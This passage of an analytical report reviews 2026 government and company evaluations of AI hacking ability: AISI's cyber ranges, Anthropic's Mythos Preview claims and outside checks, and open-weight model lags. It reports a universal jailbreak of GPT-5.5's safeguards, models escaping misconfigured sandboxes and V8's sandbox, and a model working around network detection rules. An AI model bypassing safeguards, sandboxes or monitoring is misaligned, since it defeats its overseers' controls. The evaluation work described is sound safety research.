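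The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is better supported. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, the highest share of any model AISI had tested, while GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. AISI regarded the similar results of the two companies' models as evidence that hacking ability was a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, models from any developer should get better at hacking as they improve in those areas.

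AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

Two weeks later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card that the model's failure on an OT range limited how large its improvement was, and that limit no longer held. According to The Decoder, Anthropic supplied the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the higher scores better describe the model that organisations outside the company were using.

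The table lists the results in order of publication. The last column gives the range of true success rates on The Last Ones consistent with each count.

| Model | Published | Average steps, The Last Ones | Completions, The Last Ones | Completions, Cooling Tower | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | None | 7–65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None | 0–31% |
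| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card | April 2026 | Not given | 1 of 10 | None | 0–45% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's evaluation | 30 April 2026 | About 22 | 2 of 10 | None | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's later figure | 13 May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 | None | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 13 May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26–88% |

### How much ten attempts can establish

The intervals in the table come from a standard exact method, which assumes that a model has the same chance of finishing on every attempt. For three completions in ten attempts, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or more times in only 2.5% of sets of ten, and a model with a 65% chance would finish three or fewer times equally rarely. Ten attempts can therefore show that a model sometimes finishes, but they give only a very rough estimate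 of how often.

The rise from three completions in ten attempts to six in ten is weak evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the earlier one would account for three or fewer of the nine completions about 18% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. At Opus prices, all 80 would cost less than $7,000. Time may limit AISI more than money, as Ghanem said it often has only a short period with a model before its release.

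The Cooling Tower results add a little evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. AISI's April post doesn't report how many attempts the first checkpoint made on that range. If it made ten, and the two checkpoints were equally capable, all three completions would go to the newer one by luck about 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, so AISI is probably right that it is stronger, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

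Failures are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 finished none of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, but a model with a one-in-ten chance of finishing per attempt would also fail all ten 35% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex had only five attempts with the full 100 million tokens, and a model with the same chance would fail all five 59% of the time. Luck may therefore partly explain why Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, though its higher average makes luck unlikely to be the whole explanation.

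Because the success rates are uncertain, so is the cost of a successful attack. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, an attempt on The Last Ones that used the full budget would cost about $425. A completion would then cost about $1,400 at three successes in ten and about $700 at six. But the first checkpoint's success rate has an interval of 7% to 65%, so its cost per success could be anywhere from roughly $650 to more than $6,000. Even the highest of these figures is small for a company of the size the range simulates.

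### What the average number of steps adds

The average number of steps completed distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 30, which a count of full completions does not. It therefore shows the progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, when the number of completions stayed at zero. It also supports the view that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are close, since both averaged around 22 steps according to The Decoder's description of AISI's 30 April chart.

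Much of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it finished. Those contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven attempts, only two more than Opus 4.6 averaged. This comparison slightly favors Opus 4.6, because it removes Mythos Preview's three best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's.

The steps also come in sequence, so one hard step can block all the later ones. A small improvement at that step could then raise the average by many steps, while a large improvement elsewhere might not raise it at all. The average also distorts progress because ten more steps at the end represent much more work than ten at the start.

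AISI's charts shade the area between the best and worst attempt at each token budget. For several older models, this range is less informative beyond 10 million tokens because the number of attempts drops from 10 or 15 to five.

### A network with nobody defending it

AISI's ranges had no security team on watch and lacked the defensive software that many companies install to detect or block attacks. Models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so they could keep making such mistakes until they ran out of tokens. On a monitored network, a burst of failed logins or a scan of every machine could lead the security team to cut the intruder off.

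This matters more as token budgets grow. A model given 100 million tokens does better partly because it can keep trying, but on a defended network each extra attempt is another chance to be noticed. If every step of The Last Ones carried a 5% risk of detection and expulsion, only 19% of attempts would get through all 32 steps, and three completions in ten would become about one in seventeen. The 5% figure is only an illustration. The real risk per step could be much higher or lower, and it can't be measured on these ranges.

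Other tests do show that these models were weaker at avoiding detection. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and 92% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 54% on challenges that require evasion. Irregular also said the model was limited in real attacks because it lacked certain skills, including operational security, the ability to keep an attack hidden.

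OpenAI's own ranges include a scenario in which the model has to learn a network's detection rules and then work around them. A model that trips too many defences at once is temporarily locked out. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, and the two previous OpenAI models in the comparison failed it. OpenAI records a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so even a model with a 4% chance per attempt would pass about half the time. The pass is evidence that GPT-5.5 can sometimes evade defences, but not that it can do so reliably.

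AISI had wanted defences in its ranges from early on. In his 2025 talk, Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid a monitoring system was "probably the first thing that I want to check". RAND, the American research organisation, has also called for tests that include active defenders. Ghanem said realistic ranges are rare because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks.

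AISI wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks without human help, once somebody has gained access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. When GPT-5.5's count was still one completion in ten attempts, OpenAI reported AISI's judgement in weaker terms, that the result "may indicate" the same ability. Both models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so the tests may understate what they can do.

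Although the results are limited to weakly defended networks, they matter to any organisation that has one. In response to the Mythos Preview results, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. Updates and access controls would remove many of the weaknesses the ranges rely on, and logging would help defenders notice an intruder.

Some evidence also suggests that models can link steps together in real systems. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own cloud environment, and one found a path that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five independent steps, and the model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Unlike the weaknesses in a range, this one had not been planted for a model to find. But the model had the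 owner's permission, so this test too provides little evidence about whether it could have escaped a security team's notice.

In April, AISI announced that its future ranges would have defences: active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. It expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

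## Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic's claims and the outside evidence

AISI tested Mythos Preview on networks it had built, while Anthropic based its case for the model, published on 7 April 2026, mostly on real software. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws and was too good at hacking to release publicly.

There is strong evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, mixed evidence on whether it was further ahead than the existing trend would predict, and little evidence on whether it could harm organisations that defend themselves. People who argued over whether Anthropic's claims were exaggerated often treated these three questions as one.

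### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning.

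The search method was simple. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then read the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

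One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported range but not its start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the code would treat the number as both before the gap and beyond all the data received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash.

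The thousand runs that produced the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Anthropic thought another flaw it showcased, in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit. The Linux results were more serious. In under a day and for less than $2,000, the model used flaws that were already public to build an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

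Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that the model was given 35 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and solved every one on all ten attempts. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer very informative about its best models.

Anthropic therefore limited access to the partners in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It began with 12 organisations, including Anthropic, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100m in usage credits. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require this restriction.

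### Checking the thousands of flaws

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the unpublished documents. When it releases a document, anyone can confirm that the file existed in April. Anthropic acknowledged that until then, a hash proves nothing about the contents.

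Anthropic extrapolated the figure of "thousands" from 198 of the model's reports. Contractors reviewed these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and Anthropic assumed that the rest would hold up equally well. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, relayed a complaint by Tom's Hardware that this was too little evidence for such a large claim. The sample was also not random, because Anthropic sent the bugs it considered most severe to human reviewers first.

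Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May reviewers had assessed a larger sample of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms did most of this work. The reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the same share holds for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated this way, nearly 3,900 are serious. This supports the claim of "thousands", although reviewers rejected more than a third of the ratings they checked.

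Software maintainers were about as strict. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's ledger of disclosures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude rated every flaw high or critical that maintainers did, then maintainers confirmed about 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, not far from the 62.4% in May.

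Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But the withdrawn findings were 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, which is roughly what a 91% rate would predict, though some of the 2,096 findings sent to maintainers without a confirmed fix may also turn out to be wrong.

His other objections are harder to answer. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but the ledger had 202, and in 18 cases maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 claimed findings were in the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

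The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against the model. Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and says some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

### Why a count of discoveries isn't a pass rate

Unlike AISI's pass rates, a count of discoveries isn't measured against a fixed number of attempts. It grows with the model's skill, but also with the money spent, the amount of code searched and the number of people checking the results.

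Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview, and found totals 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100m in free credits, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of the spending. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

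The same doubt applies to Mozilla's results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Without the budgets for both searches, readers cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the models' skill.

Anthropic did run one discovery test with a known number of attempts. It gives each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and reached level 5, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets. This is better evidence of improvement than the thousands of zero-days, although level 5 was still rare, at about one run in 700. The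 test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it.

### Whether the model improved

The improvement is clearest in exploit writing. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported results on three benchmarks, two of them new, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The table combines these results with two of Anthropic's from April. The earlier model is Opus 4.6 unless the table notes otherwise.

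| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Earlier model | Who ran Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | 181 exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Ran its own code on 21 | None | Anthropic, with results verified by the benchmark's authors |
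| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 | Anthropic |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35m | $20m (next-best model) | Anthropic |

Anthropic ran its own model on all five tests, which is a weakness. ExploitBench has the strongest outside check, because Anthropic gave every result and transcript to the researchers who wrote it, at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. A program does the scoring and replays each exploit under several random memory layouts, so that a memorised address won't pass. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author, wrote that in one case the model carried out a plan that he and another expert had discussed but dismissed as too complex.

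Almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploit writing than GPT-5.5. Others had reported a tie. According to Epoch, some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks. The gap appeared when testers used harder benchmarks and the April checkpoint, the version that partners received.

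It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, and the sceptics' case is strongest here. Their most cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding bugs. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. He argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model, including the security expertise built into that system.

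The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that AISLE had shown its models the relevant code, along with a description of the flaw and hints, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* added that the small models had flagged the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases but also raised false alarms in 12 out of 18. At those rates, if one piece of code in a thousand contained a flaw, somebody would have to check about 667 warnings for each real flaw.

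Fort replied in the comments on *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* that his critics had confused a toy experiment with AISLE's full system. He said the full system matches and sometimes beats Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in heavily audited software, though he has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But Anthropic also ran its model inside a system that chose files and filtered reports, so its zero-days don't show what the model contributes by itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that AISLE's report and a second replication both left open whether Mythos Preview was still better at building exploits.

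The best outside test of Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities was unplanned. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI scanners when they received the model's results. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead maintainer, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that one of the model's five findings was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false, and one was a bug that was not a security flaw. He saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

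SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later curl release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, all of medium or low severity, which a community effort had found after Mythos Preview's single discovery. One of them had been in the code for 25 years, so it was almost certainly there when Mythos Preview searched it. Epoch's reading, that older AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found, therefore can't fully explain why the model found only one.

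Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably narrower, consisting of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Most of the evidence fits this, though the severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger count against the second part. Fewer false alarms still matter a great deal in practice, because checking reports takes up people's time.

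### Whether it left the earlier trend

Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so that trend would have reached the same score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably above the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

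Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran all of these tests except AISI's. AISI had not published an average score for the model's completions of Cooling Tower, so Epoch could not include them, and the index may slightly understate the lead.

As with AISI's time horizons, two results above the index's trend line are too few to show whether the trend itself has sped up. Anthropic reported faster growth on SCONE-bench, where the money its models could steal had doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. This is weak evidence about hacking in general, because the test has only 12 contracts and Mythos Preview's lead came largely from being the only model to exploit all of them.

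### Whether defended organisations were in danger

Nobody had tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack hardened networks autonomously. AISI left the question open because its ranges had no defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* still reported, as a finding, that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The lack of a test doesn't show that the model is either safe or dangerous.

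An outside tester, unnamed in Anthropic's system card, found that the model was good at escaping from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code, when the sandbox had known flaws or configuration mistakes. The model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, and the ExploitGym results above came from runs with security protections switched off.

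On ExploitBench, however, V8's own sandbox was on, and Mythos Preview escaped it in over half of the 41 cases. Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that chained four flaws to break out of both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. These results show that the model could defeat some technical barriers, but not what would happen when a security team noticed the intrusion.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was released publicly and no catastrophe followed. This is only modestly reassuring if, as Epoch concluded, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5's public version also had safeguards, although AISI found a way around them.

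Slow patching is a more definite danger. Anthropic reported that the model could turn a published fix into a working exploit without help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. An organisation with a good security team could still be exposed if it takes a month to install updates. Smaller firms are probably more exposed, and they are already targets. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

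### Later Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its system card, as Epoch quotes it, describes the model as far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in skills such as exploit writing but "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview". On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete multi-step attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. On a private Anthropic test built from open-source projects, the three models triggered a crash 80%, 76.7% and 61.5% of the time, respectively. The small gain over two months fits a one-off jump better than a steeper trend, although this evidence covers only one company's models over a short period.

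Irregular told Epoch that scores on its benchmark can be compared between developers, but Anthropic published these figures itself. In its latest posts, up to 1 October 2026, AISI announced no cyber scores for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic had halted external cyber tests over the summer. Anthropic still treats its newest models as needing control, and in October it set up three access tiers that let vetted security professionals use models including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with fewer requests blocked.

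The most recent outside check is again from curl, although Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model was involved. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project reports of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but far too often called bugs vulnerabilities, and he noted that curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

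## American and British tests of Chinese open-weight models

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to chosen partners because it had never published the model's parameters. Once a developer publishes them, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy the model, remove its refusals and run it unobserved. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and both government institutes have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. Most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. AISI regards that gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

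### How testers calculate a frontier lag

A frontier lag is how many months an open-weight model trails the closed frontier. The tester gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar score, and counts the months between the two releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the closed model with the most similar score on AISI's narrow cyber tasks was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the lag at 4.3 months. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he read this figure from AISI's chart.

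The method gives only a rough estimate of the lag because few closed models mark the frontier. On Clark's reading, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so it lagged by five to eight months. AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and reported a lag of five months.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. A slightly weaker model can be six months behind if the frontier has barely moved in that time, while a much weaker model may be only three or four months behind after a jump like the one in April 2026.

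The starting point for the count also matters a little, because Chinese developers sometimes sell access to a model before they publish its parameters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. For a defender worried about uncontrolled copies, the relevant date is when the parameters are published.

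CAISI tests recent American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the lag doesn't reflect what the public can use. An attacker blocked by a closed model's filters may get more help from an open model that is officially four months behind.

### CAISI's capability scale

AISI mostly compares average success rates on one fixed set of tasks. CAISI wants to combine many benchmarks into one number, so it borrows item response theory from the design of school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance *p* of solving the task follows from the difference:

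ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A 75% chance means odds of three to one. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model's score accounts for how hard its tasks were. It then scales the scores so that 400 points equal a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and a lead of *D* points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(*D*/400).

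In its evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI gave the model 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 460 points, which multiplies the odds of success by about 14. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points multiplies them by about 3. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

| If V4 Pro's chance on a task is | Opus 4.6's chance would be | GPT-5.5's chance would be |
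|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The three models perform similarly on easy tasks but very differently on the hard task in the top row, so a test suite with many easy tasks can make a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is.

The scale's weakness is that it gives each model a single ability. The formula gives Opus 4.6 the better chance on every task, yet V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. On hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. V4 Pro's overall score of 800 therefore averages very good performance in competition mathematics with much weaker performance in hacking. The stated margin of ±28 points doesn't account for this problem or for the choice of benchmarks.

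CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model by release date and drawing a straight line through each country's best models. In May it judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the American frontier took six months to gain the next 200 points and less than three months to gain the 261 after that. A gap of hundreds of points could therefore mean a long lag in early 2026 and a much shorter one by the summer.

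### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI's first large comparison, published in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models against GPT-5, two smaller OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved 20% to 80% more tasks. It also reports that the two countries' models scored similarly on science questions and mathematics. On Cybench's 40 challenges, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

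Two months later CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the most capable Chinese model in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier.

That figure covers cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally. The hacking part had one current benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of it and estimated the rest from the model's fitted ability. This gave V4 Pro a score of 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model. GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

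CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a separate scale for hacking ability. It matches the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was about six months overall but only four for hacking. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was still well behind the best closed models, scoring 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond against 71% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Mythos Preview.

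CAISI also sent 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state such a purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend on users stating malicious intent, so they would do little to stop someone who leaves it out.

### The British estimate, and two answers for DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI published its first public study of how far open-weight models lag in July 2026. On a 70-task subset of its narrow suite, with its usual five attempts and 2.5-million-token cap, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the models best at hacking that were released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. V4 Pro lagged by five months. When AISI repeated the comparison on the full 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same earlier models.

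The lag was longer on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI combined the two kinds of test into its headline estimate of four to seven months. It compared this with the lag of six to ten months it had measured in unpublished internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025.

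The headline makes V4 Pro look slightly better than it is. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model even when it came out. V4 Pro must therefore have lagged the best models on that range by more than seven months.

CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro and AISI's five-month figure come from different domains, tasks and matching models, so the institutes disagree less than they seem to.

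| Model | Tester | Test | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
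| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

A cyber-only figure from CAISI might not have been any lower than eight for V4 Pro, because hacking was one of the model's weaker areas relative to Opus 4.6 and mathematics pulled its average up. The choice of domains therefore may not explain the discrepancy, even though cyber counts for only a fifth of CAISI's result and GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in cyber.

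Task difficulty is a better explanation. Of AISI's 70 tasks, 43 are at the two lowest levels and only eight are at expert level, while CAISI chose difficult challenges. V4 Pro trails the frontier by more on hard tasks, including AISI's own cyber range, than on easier ones. The rest of the gap may be rounding, because the choice between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 as the nearest match alone changes the estimate by three months.

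The institutes agree almost exactly on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, although they used different tasks. That agreement is the best evidence that the lag on short tasks had shrunk to about four months by the summer of 2026. Even so, AISI warned against assuming that open models would later match the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did no special elicitation for them. It also found them much cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, against $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On narrow tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts partly make up for a weaker model on short tasks, but they help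 much less on a long attack where the model keeps getting stuck at the same place.

### Kimi K3, the joint assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They tested the model on The Last Ones and the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench.

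The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in Chrome's V8 engine and date from after 2023. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, much as an attacker can study a published update and target users who haven't installed it. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model writes exploits, not whether it can find flaws. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and 16 flags record how far it gets. Early flags show that it reached the faulty code or crashed the program. Later ones show that it could read and write memory at will, and the highest level is arbitrary code execution, running the attacker's own code on the target.

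CAISI reports the percentage of available flags captured, so a model can score fairly well without completing an attack. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But arbitrary code execution matters more to someone trying to take over a computer, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 on average.

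In its own report, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The three-point increase is too large to be sampling noise alone, so the institutes had probably changed something in the setup. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by far more than three points.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which proves that it can do so but not how often. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. The institutes concluded, as AISI had about Mythos Preview, that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had directed it and given it access.

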